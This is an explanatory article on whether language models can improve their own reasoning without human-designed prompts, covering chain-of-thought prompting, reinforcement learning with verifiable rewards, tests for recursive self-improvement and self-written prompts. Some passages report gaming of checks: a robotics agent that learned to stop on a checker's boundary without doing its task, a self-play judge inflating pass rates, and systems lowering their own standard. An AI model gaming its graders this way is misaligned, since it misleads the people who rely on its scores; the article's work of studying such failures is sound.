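# Can a language model improve its own reasoning without human-designed prompts?

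## What it means for a model to reason by itself

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Repeating this loop produces long answers, computer programs and mathematical proofs. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes reasoning in these models as repeated next-token prediction. "Reasoning" here usually means reaching an answer through intermediate steps. A model improves its own reasoning when it gets better at this using material or judgments it produced itself. It is hard to settle how far this can go without people designing the process, partly because "without people" can mean several things.

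Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They then usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers so that it follows instructions. During use, or inference, the parameters no longer change, and anything specific to the task comes from the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A prompt can contain a bare question, an instruction, or a few solved examples for the model to follow. Researchers call following such examples in-context learning, although the parameters stay the same. Unlike an improvement to the parameters, a better prompt therefore helps only while it is in use.

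Reinforcement learning is one way of changing the model's parameters. Developers have the model attempt a problem several times, score each attempt, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, rather than giving it text to imitate. Answers are checked with a verifier, which can be an answer key, a program that runs the model's code, a proof checker, or sometimes another model. When answers can be checked this way, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is important to the question of whether a model can find its own way of reasoning because the score shows only whether an attempt succeeded, not how to succeed.

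### Chain-of-thought prompting

Early language models did badly at school arithmetic. To measure this, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. People wrote both the problems and their step-by-step solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats. The written solution calculates 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, then 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

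*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) found that a model does much better on such problems if the examples in its prompt include intermediate steps. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, solved 15.6% of GSM8K when the examples gave only the final answers, and 46.9% when the researchers wrote out the steps in eight examples. Models have since largely mastered such problems. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

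Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The starting score was lower than Wei's because the model had no examples. Wei's 46.9% came from worked examples and did not involve the added sentence, though later accounts often conflate the two experiments.

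Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps helped LaMDA, a Google model, but that the gain depended on what the steps contained and on their coming before the answer. The model scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with them. To test whether the gain came merely from producing more text, and so from more computation, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, and it scored 6.4%. When it wrote the steps after the answer, it scored 6.1%.

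Performance also depended on who wrote the prompt. On a task of tracking a coin through several flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two authors failed to write a prompt that got models to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Since the model and the task stayed the same, success depended on a person's skill at describing the procedure.

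### Reasoning "with" a model and reasoning "by" a model

Many methods followed. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by three stages: *generating* the reasoning steps, *evaluating* them, and *controlling* how many there are and how far ahead the process looks. A researcher may write the prompt that generates the steps, or have the model write it. The evaluator may be the model itself, a second model or a Python interpreter. Control can be as simple as following one chain of steps to its end. It can also involve sampling several chains and choosing the most common final answer (a majority vote), or running a search that drops an unpromising line and returns to an earlier one.

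A search of this kind needs a control program that keeps track of it and calls the model as a subroutine. Plaat and colleagues describe the result as reasoning *with* language models, "not by" them. They wrote in 2024 that moving from the first to the second "remains future work". They also argue that in methods like Self-Refine and Reflexion, an engineer has written the metacognition, psychologists' term for reasoning about reasoning, into the prompt or the control program, even though the methods' names suggest a model examining its own thoughts.

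### Beth's cookies, three ways

Beth's problem is easy enough to show where each decision sits.

Suppose first that a researcher types the problem and adds "Let's think step by step". The model writes that four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, that 8 dozen is 96, and that 96 / 16 is 6. The model does the arithmetic, but the researcher decided that it should work in steps, and the procedure includes no evaluation. If the model had begun with 4 + 2 = 6 dozen, it could have gone on to 72 cookies and an answer of 4.5, and nothing in the procedure would have prompted it to correct the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable.

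A tree search deals with the bad first step by keeping alternatives open. The best-known version, Tree of Thoughts, uses one prompt to propose steps, another to judge them, and an outside program to run the search. For Beth, the program might prompt the model for three first steps and get back "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" and "24 / 16 = 1.5 cookies each per batch". It then prompts the model to rate how promising each one looks. The second gets a low rating, so the program drops it. The other two both lead to 6, by different routes. A three-step sum doesn't need this much machinery, and its designers tested it on harder problems such as the Game of 24, a number puzzle on which it reached 74%. The model generates and evaluates every step, but the system still counts as reasoning "with" a model because a human-written program decides which branches to follow and when to stop.

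A model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers can be given the problem alone, with no instructions and no outside program directing it. It might calculate 96 and then 6, recheck whether "4, 2 dozen batches" means four batches of 24, confirm that it does, multiply 6 by 16 as a check, and stop. Generation, evaluation and control all happen within one stream of text. Saying that the model "decides" to check its work means that the next step depends on its parameters and the text so far, with no outside controller. It doesn't imply intention. People made their choices earlier, when they selected the training problems and the rule for scoring answers.

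In 2024 Plaat and colleagues wrote that they knew of no language model that controlled how many reasoning steps it took, or that stopped once its answer was good enough. That claim is now out of date. In *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned through reinforcement learning to spend more thinking time on problems by re-evaluating its first approach, without an external control loop. The claim still appears in the journal version of the 2024 survey, *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, December 2025), although that article also discusses DeepSeek's models. The journal version drops the "not by" remark from the corresponding passage, which now places control "outside the core LLM".

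One could still defend the claim by requiring that a model stop because it has judged its answer good enough. Longer traces on hard problems show that length responds to difficulty, but not that the model stopped for this reason. However, this requirement is stronger than control over the number of steps, which trained models do have.

Plaat and colleagues use the term "intrinsic reasoning" when a model does the reasoning itself, using abilities acquired in training rather than external prompts and methods. The term describes where the reasoning happens but not how the model got the ability. Their survey also describes Stream of Search, a project that trained a model on written-out search trees, including dead ends, so that it could search without an outside program. That model reasons intrinsically when it is used, but it follows a procedure that people designed and moved from a program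 into the model's parameters.

### Three readings of "without human-designed prompts"

In the weakest sense, a model reasons by itself if nobody tells it to reason when they use it. Models could do this before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so its guidance came from the training data rather than the prompt. The model then wrote out its working without being told to and solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the answer.

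A stricter reading rules out any human-written reasoning procedure, including worked solutions to imitate, search trees, and a prescribed order of splitting a problem up, solving the parts and checking the result. The model would have to develop its own method. Anand and colleagues centre their survey on a similar question, whether reasoning can emerge "without task-specific reasoning supervision". Reinforcement learning on final answers is the obvious candidate, since an answer key doesn't specify how to reach the answers.

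On the strictest reading, a model reasons by itself only if people also don't set the goal or the score. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a person wrote the question and recorded 6 as the right answer. Without that human input, the model would have to find its own problems and its own standard of success. Replacing the answer key with the model's confidence in its answers does not fully satisfy this reading, because a person still chose to reward confidence.

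The strictest reading may be impossible for any language model to meet. Pretraining already scores a model on how well it predicts its training text, and that text is full of people reasoning in textbook solutions, proofs, forum arguments and explanations of how to split a bill. A model that predicts such text well has learned how people set out a line of thought, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Kojima's experiment is hard to explain otherwise. One sentence with no arithmetic in it raised accuracy by thirty points, so most of what the model needed must have been in place beforehand (some of it perhaps from instruction tuning, which is also human guidance). This doesn't prove that the strictest reading is impossible to meet. A developer could try to remove worked reasoning from the training text, but ordinary prose uses "because" and "so" so often that it is unclear what would be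 left to learn a language from.

### Six human inputs

If no language model is free of human reasoning, we can still compare methods by which human contributions they remove and which they keep. The three stages are too coarse for this because they start after someone has asked a question and leave out training. A fuller checklist has six entries: the instructions, the problems, example reasoning, the scoring rule, control of search and stopping, and the update rule (the procedure that uses results to change the model). The table applies this checklist to the three treatments of Beth's problem, leaving out the scoring and updating in the earlier training that all three models share.

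| Human input | Step-by-step prompt | Outside tree search | Model trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A person writes them | A person writes prompts for proposing and for judging steps | None at the moment of use |
| Problems | People | People | People, in training and in use |
| Example reasoning | Training text, plus any solutions in the prompt | Training text, plus any examples in the prompts | Training text, plus written solutions for some models |
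| Scoring rule | None | The model rates steps in a format that people set | An answer key or checking program from people |
| Control of search and stopping | The model writes one chain and ends it | A program that people wrote | The model |
| Update rule | None; the parameters stay fixed | None; the parameters stay fixed | A training algorithm that people chose |

The entries do not carry equal weight, so adding them up would be misleading. Anand and colleagues argue that reasoning in language models is "a family of scaffolded behaviors" rather than a single ability, and that it is shaped by the supervision, memory and evaluation around the model as well as by its size. The last column fits that description. Unlike the tree search, the trained model does not need written instructions or an outside controller, but it does need a human-made score and update rule, neither of which the step-by-step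 prompt needed.

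## Tests proposed for genuine self-improvement

The six-entry checklist shows what people contributed to a method, but not how much of that a model would have to take over before it counts as improving itself, or what evidence would settle the question. Researchers proposed several tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. The proposals differ partly because some concern who runs the learning and others what it achieves.

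### Who controls the learning

In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) take their test from the psychology of learning. In their example, an athlete taking up a new sport works out what she can already do and what the sport demands, plans drills, and tracks her progress, calling in a coach when practice alone stops helping. They call these activities metacognitive knowledge, planning and evaluation. Metacognitive knowledge covers the learner's abilities, the tasks, and the available ways of learning. Planning means deciding what to learn and how, and evaluation means checking whether the plan worked in order to improve the next one. An agent (a language model connected to tools and memory) is working on the task when it corrects a wrong answer. It moves to the metacognitive level, one level above the learning itself, if it notices that such corrections rarely help and changes how it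 learns.

Every self-improving system needs someone or something to choose its tasks, methods and measure of success. Liu and van der Schaar call this metacognition extrinsic if people build the choices into a fixed procedure, and intrinsic if the agent makes them as it learns. They favour intrinsic metacognition for practical reasons. People have to redesign a procedure that relies on known answers to maths problems before it will suit skills without an answer key. A fixed procedure can also stop working as the agent improves, for instance once the agent is better at producing answers than at judging them.

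Liu and van der Schaar use what they call functional autonomy to answer the objection that a person always starts the process, even if only by instructing the agent to reflect on its learning. They accept this, but consider control intrinsic if the agent "makes the decisions that shape its ongoing learning dynamics". STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own solutions when they reach the right answer, does not meet this criterion because the model neither tracks its progress nor changes the procedure.

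Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is harder to classify. It writes each new skill as a Python function, stores it in a library, and proposes its next task based on what it can already do. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts. Liu and van der Schaar count its knowledge and planning as intrinsic, although its way of acquiring skills never changes. But they also list Voyager among the agents whose designers prompted them to seek new experiences, so it is unclear whether the agent or its designers decided that it should explore.

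Functional autonomy can handle this case if we apply it to one decision at a time. Voyager's choice of its next task depends on skills it has already learned, so the designers could not have fixed that choice in advance. Its preference for novelty and its learning procedure stay the same whatever it learns, so the designers made those decisions. Voyager therefore passes on the first decision and fails on the other two, which a single label for the whole system would hide.

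Liu and van der Schaar warn that a fully independent agent could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from human values, so they suggest that people and agents share control. Their evidence that intrinsic control helps comes from three case studies, and they say the idea needs systematic testing. They suggest measuring how fast an agent improves, how efficiently it learns an unfamiliar task, or how good its individual judgments are, such as its estimates of difficulty. Checking individual judgments is the most direct test, but it would often require knowing what would have happened had the agent chosen differently.

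### Five claims and the evidence for them

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that papers make about self-improving systems and sets out what evidence each one needs. Two of the claims concern the *improver*, the procedure that proposes changes to the system.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | Both systems tested on tasks that played no part in development, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets | Rising scores during development |
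| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | An independent test of each retained version on the same tasks | A test only at the end |
| Repeatability: running the process again produces gains again | Two or more full reruns, each with an independent test | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Better improver: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test, which gives both improvers the same starting system and budget | A better final product, or an improver that the system can edit |
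| Compounding: the gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests showing growing gains, with the total cost | A few successful rounds |

A system can satisfy a claim lower in the table without satisfying those above it. For example, a later improver may be better than an earlier one even if the run that produced it shows no steady gains. A process with a fixed improver can satisfy the first three claims, and Chen and colleagues note that many useful systems are of this kind.

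A simple calculation shows why rising development scores are weak evidence. Suppose a process scores a system and then *N* proposed changes on a noisy test, keeping each change that beats the best score so far. Suppose none of the changes makes a real difference. If the errors are independent, the *i*th score has a 1/*i* chance of being the highest yet, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1). With 99 useless changes, the process accepts 4.2 of them on average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the apparent gain averages about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise. Errors in real systems are often correlated, so this is a reference point and not an estimate of how much reported progress is false. Testing the final system on tasks not used to choose between versions removes this source of error.

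Fresh tasks don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the judge used in development. Chen and colleagues use λ for the share of the judge's bias that the final grader also has, from 0 for none of it to 1 for the same judge used in the same way. On average, the final test overstates the real gain by λ times the increase in the bias. They cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge went from passing 72% of its answers to 94%, while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so a grader from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

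Changes can pass a careful series of checks without enabling a system to do its intended task. In one robotics project, every accepted change had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

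### The swap test

In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so a larger gain in a later round could mean either that the improver got better or that the system had become easier to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if the system's state fully determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can distinguish between these explanations.

An example with invented numbers shows how the swap test separates them. A system scores 40. Its original improver raises the score to 50 and also produces a rewritten improver, which then raises it to 65. The rewritten improver looks better because it added 15 points rather than 10. To check, researchers give each improver a copy of the original system and the same budget, then test the results on fresh tasks. The table shows one possible outcome and what the original improver would have done with the later system.

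| Starting system (invented scores) | Gain with original improver | Gain with rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, at 40 | 10 (observed in the run) | 10 (requires a swap) |
| System after one round, at 50 | 15 (requires a swap) | 15 (observed in the run) |

Here the two improvers are equally good, and the extra 5 points came because the system was easier to improve at 50. If the rewritten improver had added 18 points to the original system, it would have been 8 points better than the other improver from that start. The test can also show that an improver is getting better when the gains in a run shrink because the system is close to its maximum score.

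To compare two improvers, researchers have to start both from an identical system, or run both on every system in a stated set and compare the average gains. Matching the starting systems by score isn't enough. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems that both score zero, though any improver would raise one score by 0.1 and the other by 0.8.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the revised improver must beat its predecessor and also produce a real gain. If the original improver lowers a score by 6 points and the revised one lowers it by 2, the revised one is 4 points better but still does harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes following the improver through a second revision. An updated improver would produce two new versions of itself, one using its earlier knowledge and the other using what it has learned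 since. The second version would have to beat both the first and the improver that produced them. Unlike a single swap, this would show whether experience helps an improver improve itself.

The few results so far are mixed. In tests of a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original improver added 4.9. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, report that the advantage lasted over five rounds, with total gains of 26.2 points for the updated improver and 20.7 for the original. The gain per round fell for both, so the result suggests that the updated improver is better but doesn't show that progress accelerates. The matched budget also excluded the resources used to update the improver. Two improvers for another system, AIDE², produced average final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 over three runs each, a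 result its developers called inconclusive.

Swapping the improver is straightforward if it is a separate program, but harder if the same model solves the problems and judges the solutions. Researchers could have a later version of the model teach a copy of an earlier version, but the copy might then improve because of the later model's knowledge of the subject rather than a better method of improvement. The result would be evidence of a better improver only if the teaching excluded that knowledge.

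### What the 2026 census found

Chen and colleagues also counted how often researchers provide the evidence needed to support their claims. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 papers. In 114 of them, the researchers ran and evaluated an improvement process, and 90 of those 114 papers described their systems as recursive self-improvement. The figures below are for those 90.

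Of the 90 studies, 81 tested their systems in some way beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) used tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions or settings. Twenty (22%) independently tested two or more reruns of the whole process, while 66 reported a single run or didn't say how many. Of the 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains, 27 tested the system across rounds. Only 33 of the 90 compared their method with another use of the same budget, such as a longer search with the original system.

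Evidence for better improvers was scarcer. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the proposed process. Only 4 studies compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Another 3 used identical starting points without stating that the budgets matched, 7 compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, 9 made other comparisons, and 3 made none. Comparison with a frozen improver tests whether letting the improver change helps overall, but it doesn't show which improver is better from a common start, because the two runs soon contain different systems.

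An AI assistant first classified the papers in the census, and a human coder independently classified a random sample of 30. The two disagreed on 177 entries, and a third reader sided with the human on 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the recursive self-improvement studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% tested reruns. These percentages are imprecise because the sample contains only 22 such studies, but they suggest that the full census overstates how common product testing is. The count of 4 out of 26 is more reliable because a person classified all of those comparisons separately.

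The census records what papers report, so a missing experiment does not mean that a test failed. It also omits work that doesn't use the phrase, including much of the older research on self-training. As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the same questions to 20 established works, only two of which their search had found. Nineteen had at least partly separate product tests, but only five tested reruns. Eight claimed a better improver, and one of these eight ran a swap test with matched budgets.

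### Gains that last, transfer and help later updates

In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for gains on tasks, abilities that the system retains, and better procedures for making later updates. They argue that repeating an optimisation process doesn't by itself make it recursive. They judge that existing systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing updates, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

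Requiring gains to last excludes methods that only revise the current answer. A model that corrects an error in its working but carries nothing over to the next problem has improved only that answer. Retaining a change doesn't guarantee continued progress. In one medical system that the census covers, the error rate on the data used for feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds, but the gain added by each round on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third.

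Transfer is harder to achieve. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark for data-driven scientific research, compared 24 evolved versions of AI agents with their starting versions on 20 test tasks. The overall changes ranged from a loss of 3.34% to a gain of 2.62%, and half were losses. Every evolved version got worse on at least 8 tasks. All six evolved versions of the agent system EvoScientist improved overall, while all six of another system, SIA-H, declined.

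A gain can also transfer from one underlying model to another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AIDE²'s improvements to a research agent depended on the model used during development. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems, the improved agent outscored the original with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 1858, compared with 1796 for the original agent running the more expensive Fable 5. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error. These results support the claim that AIDE² produced a better agent, but they leave open whether that agent had become better at producing further improvements, which was the question in the inconclusive swap test.

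The surveys disagree about how much human involvement a self-improving system may have. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a repeated process that runs without continuing human supervision, but they allow outside teachers and verifiers. A fixed, human-designed training loop can therefore qualify. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. It writes each update as *x*ₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(*x*ₜ), where *x* is the whole system, including its improvement mechanism, Imp. A recursive system can therefore change that mechanism.

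That survey grades systems on five levels. At level 1, people make every change. At level 2, the system suggests changes, and people check and apply them. At level 3, the system makes and checks its own changes through a fixed mechanism. At level 4, it can also rewrite that mechanism and sustain progress within a limited domain, and at level 5 this ability carries over to many domains. The scale is useful for describing autonomy, but a system that can rewrite its mechanism won't necessarily improve it, so a level 4 claim would still need evidence such as a swap test.

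Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in a different survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed fell into the bounded category. *AI4AI Survey* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that people still largely set the goals and decide what counts as progress. Open-ended improvement is difficult to measure because a system that rewrites its own standard can raise its score by lowering the standard. Researchers would still need an outside test to detect this, but they could keep it separate from the process that guides the system's changes.

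### Improvement, autonomy and reasoning

These tests measure different properties. Liu, Feng and colleagues treat what a system improves as independent of what drives the improvement. STaR, for instance, can improve a model's performance while people control almost everything about how it learns. It would probably satisfy Yang and colleagues' definition, because its loop can run without ongoing supervision, but it fails Liu and van der Schaar's test of intrinsic control. An agent could also choose its own tasks and methods but learn nothing useful from them.

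A system can reason by itself without improving itself. The trained model in the example of Beth's cookies controls its own steps and when it stops, but its parameters don't change as it works. A model's score can also rise without any improvement in its reasoning, because it has memorised useful facts or found a weakness in the grader. Even when the gain in accuracy is real, separate tests of the reasoning trace are needed to show that the steps the model writes down produced its answers.

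### Whether people would pass

Strict versions of these criteria, which disqualify a model for relying on human help or assessing itself unreliably, would disqualify human learners too. Other people create the language children learn, write their syllabus and mark their exams. Nobody chooses the biological process that forms their memories, which is roughly the human counterpart of an update rule. People are also poor judges of their own knowledge, as Liu and van der Schaar point out, and can mistake familiarity for understanding.

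The best reply appeals to functional autonomy. A student with a fixed syllabus can still notice that rereading isn't helping, switch to practice problems, and ask for help with the ones that remain difficult, without anyone having to redesign how the student learns each time. Liu and van der Schaar describe students moving from close supervision to independent graduate research, and suggest that agents could develop in a similar way. On this view, people pass because they make many of the decisions during their learning, even though they had little control over the conditions in which it began.

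Accepting this reply means no longer requiring models or people to set all their own goals and standards, but it doesn't weaken the need for evidence. A school that claimed to teach pupils how to learn could test the claim by giving its pupils and a comparable group equal time to study an unfamiliar subject. It couldn't run an exact swap test because it can't copy a pupil, whereas researchers can usually copy a model.

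## Prompts that models write for themselves

Instructions look like the easiest of the six human inputs for a model to take over, since a model that can follow instructions can usually write them too. An early system, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), gave a model sample questions with their answers and had it infer an instruction that would produce those answers. The prompts stopped improving after about three rounds of refinement. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind built Promptbreeder to get past this plateau, partly by having the model also rewrite the instructions it used to rewrite prompts.

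### Promptbreeder

The system described by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, works on two kinds of text. A task prompt goes to the model together with a question. A mutation prompt tells the model how to change a task prompt, for instance by making a variant of it. If P is a task prompt and M a mutation prompt, the program gives the model M followed by P, and whatever the model writes becomes the new task prompt:

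P′ = LLM(M + P)

The program can change a mutation prompt in the same way, using a third instruction, H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The researchers wrote H ("Please summarize and improve the following instruction:"), and it never changes.

A run starts with a population of 50 units, each containing a mutation prompt and usually two task prompts that the model uses one after the other. To create the first task prompts, the program joins a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", to a description of the problem, and the model continues the text. The program then repeatedly picks two units, scores them on 100 random training questions with known answers, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Of the nine ways to mutate a unit, some rewrite one prompt, some extend a list of earlier prompts, and one has the model work backwards from a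 correct solution to the instruction that might have produced it. After 20 to 30 generations, the researchers test the best unit on separate questions.

With Google's PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on the GSM8K word problems. The better of two hand-written "plan, then solve" prompts scored 60.5%, APE's prompt scored 77.9%, and a prompt from another optimiser, OPRO ("Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step"), scored 80.2%. On multiple-choice algebra questions, Promptbreeder scored 62.2% and the better hand-written prompt scored 40.2%. The results for "Let's think step by step" come from a different model, so they don't measure how much Promptbreeder improved on the best-known human prompt.

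Some of the winning prompts contain no recognisable method of reasoning. The one for GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark. For a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second of the two prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The researchers wrongly described a set of commonsense questions as maths word problems. The best evolved prompt for that set contained the same mistake but still scored 85.4%.

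The evidence that the system got better at improving prompts is weaker. The most successful mutation prompt in a GSM8K run produced a better task prompt 24% of the times it was used, but it differed from H only in the British spelling of "summarize". Three of the next five also closely match text that the researchers had supplied. The most successful type of mutation, which led to an improvement 42% of the time, generated a new mutation prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, without using the mutation prompts that had already evolved. Rewriting an existing mutation prompt worked 23% of the time. Some of these successes must be luck, because a score of 84% on 100 random questions has a standard error of almost 4 points. Fernando and colleagues found that removing any of the self-referential steps nearly always lowered the final score. This shows that varying the mutation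 prompts was useful, but a swap test would be needed to show that later ones were better than earlier ones.

People supplied Promptbreeder with 56 mutation prompts, 39 thinking styles, the problem descriptions, the labelled questions and the rule that the higher score wins. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that it develops new ways of producing prompts but not of evaluating them.

### Plans without an answer key

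*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) reuses the 39 thinking styles but needs no labelled answers. The model writes a plan for each type of task in three steps. First, it selects the styles that seem useful for a few sample questions. It then adapts them to the task, so that "break the problem into sub-problems" might become an instruction to do each arithmetic operation in order. Finally, after seeing a plan that a person wrote for a different task, it turns the adapted styles into a form with named fields. The model then fills in this form for every question of that type.

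One task gives the drawing commands for a shape and asks what the shape is. When prompted to think step by step, the model wrongly decided that the lines did not form a regular shape and answered "kite". The form it wrote for itself had fields for the start and end of each line and for whether the path closed. When it filled these in, it found seven points on a closed path and correctly answered "heptagon".

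| Accuracy | GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | GPT-4, Self-Discover | PaLM 2-L, step-by-step prompt | PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied reasoning tasks) | 75% | 81% | 60% | 67% |
| Thinking for Doing (choosing actions from what people believe) | 52% | 85% | 40% | 69% |
| MATH (sample of 200 competition problems) | 71% | 73% | 42% | 50.5% |

The gains are largest when the hard part of a task is knowing what to consider. On MATH, human experts judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's plans to be correct, but the model still got about half the answers wrong. Calculation errors caused about three quarters of its failures. Writing a plan and carrying it out also turned out to be separate abilities. Llama 2, a weaker model, wrote poor plans, but on one task it scored 52% by following GPT-4's plan, compared with 42% when told to think step by step.

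Self-Discover needs no score, which also means that it has no way to find out that a plan is bad.

### Rewriting prompts after reading failures

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an optimiser of the same name that also uses the text produced while a program runs. It is designed for programs that make one or more calls to a language model. GEPA runs the program on three training problems and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed. The model then uses this material and the current prompt to write a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three problems, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and keeps it as a candidate for further revision.

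In one program, the model answers a question by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's replacement is a page long and explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

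Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, averaged 45.2% initially, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark, while GRPO used 24,000. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%, while TextGrad, the best of the other prompt optimisers, reached 59.1%.

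GEPA's advantage over reinforcement learning depended on the task. On the two-search questions, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score by 20 points and GRPO raised it by 1. On AIME 2025, 30 competition maths problems that the model attempted five times each, GEPA added 7 correct answers out of 150 and GRPO added 16. A plausible explanation is that a prompt can easily describe what kind of document to look for, but helps less when the model can identify what an AIME problem requires but can't carry it out.

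### Reasoning traces with no reasoning prompt

If "SOLUTION" can work as well as a paragraph of advice, the prompt probably isn't teaching the model arithmetic. Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this idea more directly in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* by removing the reasoning prompt. They gave models only a question, in a plain question-and-answer format, and changed the method for choosing the first token of the reply.

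Software often uses greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily. In one of their questions, a shopper wants to buy 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. PaLM 2's greedy reply was "$60.00", which is wrong. The reply that started from the tenth most probable token began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

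Wang and Zhou chose among the ten replies without an answer key by measuring the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averaged the differences. The greedy answer scored 0.029 and the worked answer 0.994. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the highest-scoring reply contained a reasoning trace.

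| GSM8K accuracy, base models | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no reasoning prompt | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over ten ordinary samples, no reasoning prompt | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Most confident of ten first-token branches, no reasoning prompt | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt, one reply | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Ordinary sampling helped much less because the models nearly always began with a direct answer. The step-by-step prompt therefore seems to work largely by making a model more likely to start a worked solution, which it then continues using what it learned in pretraining. Researchers call this elicitation, bringing out an ability that a model already has. The prompt may do more for PaLM 2, where prompting beat branching by 12 points with a single reply.

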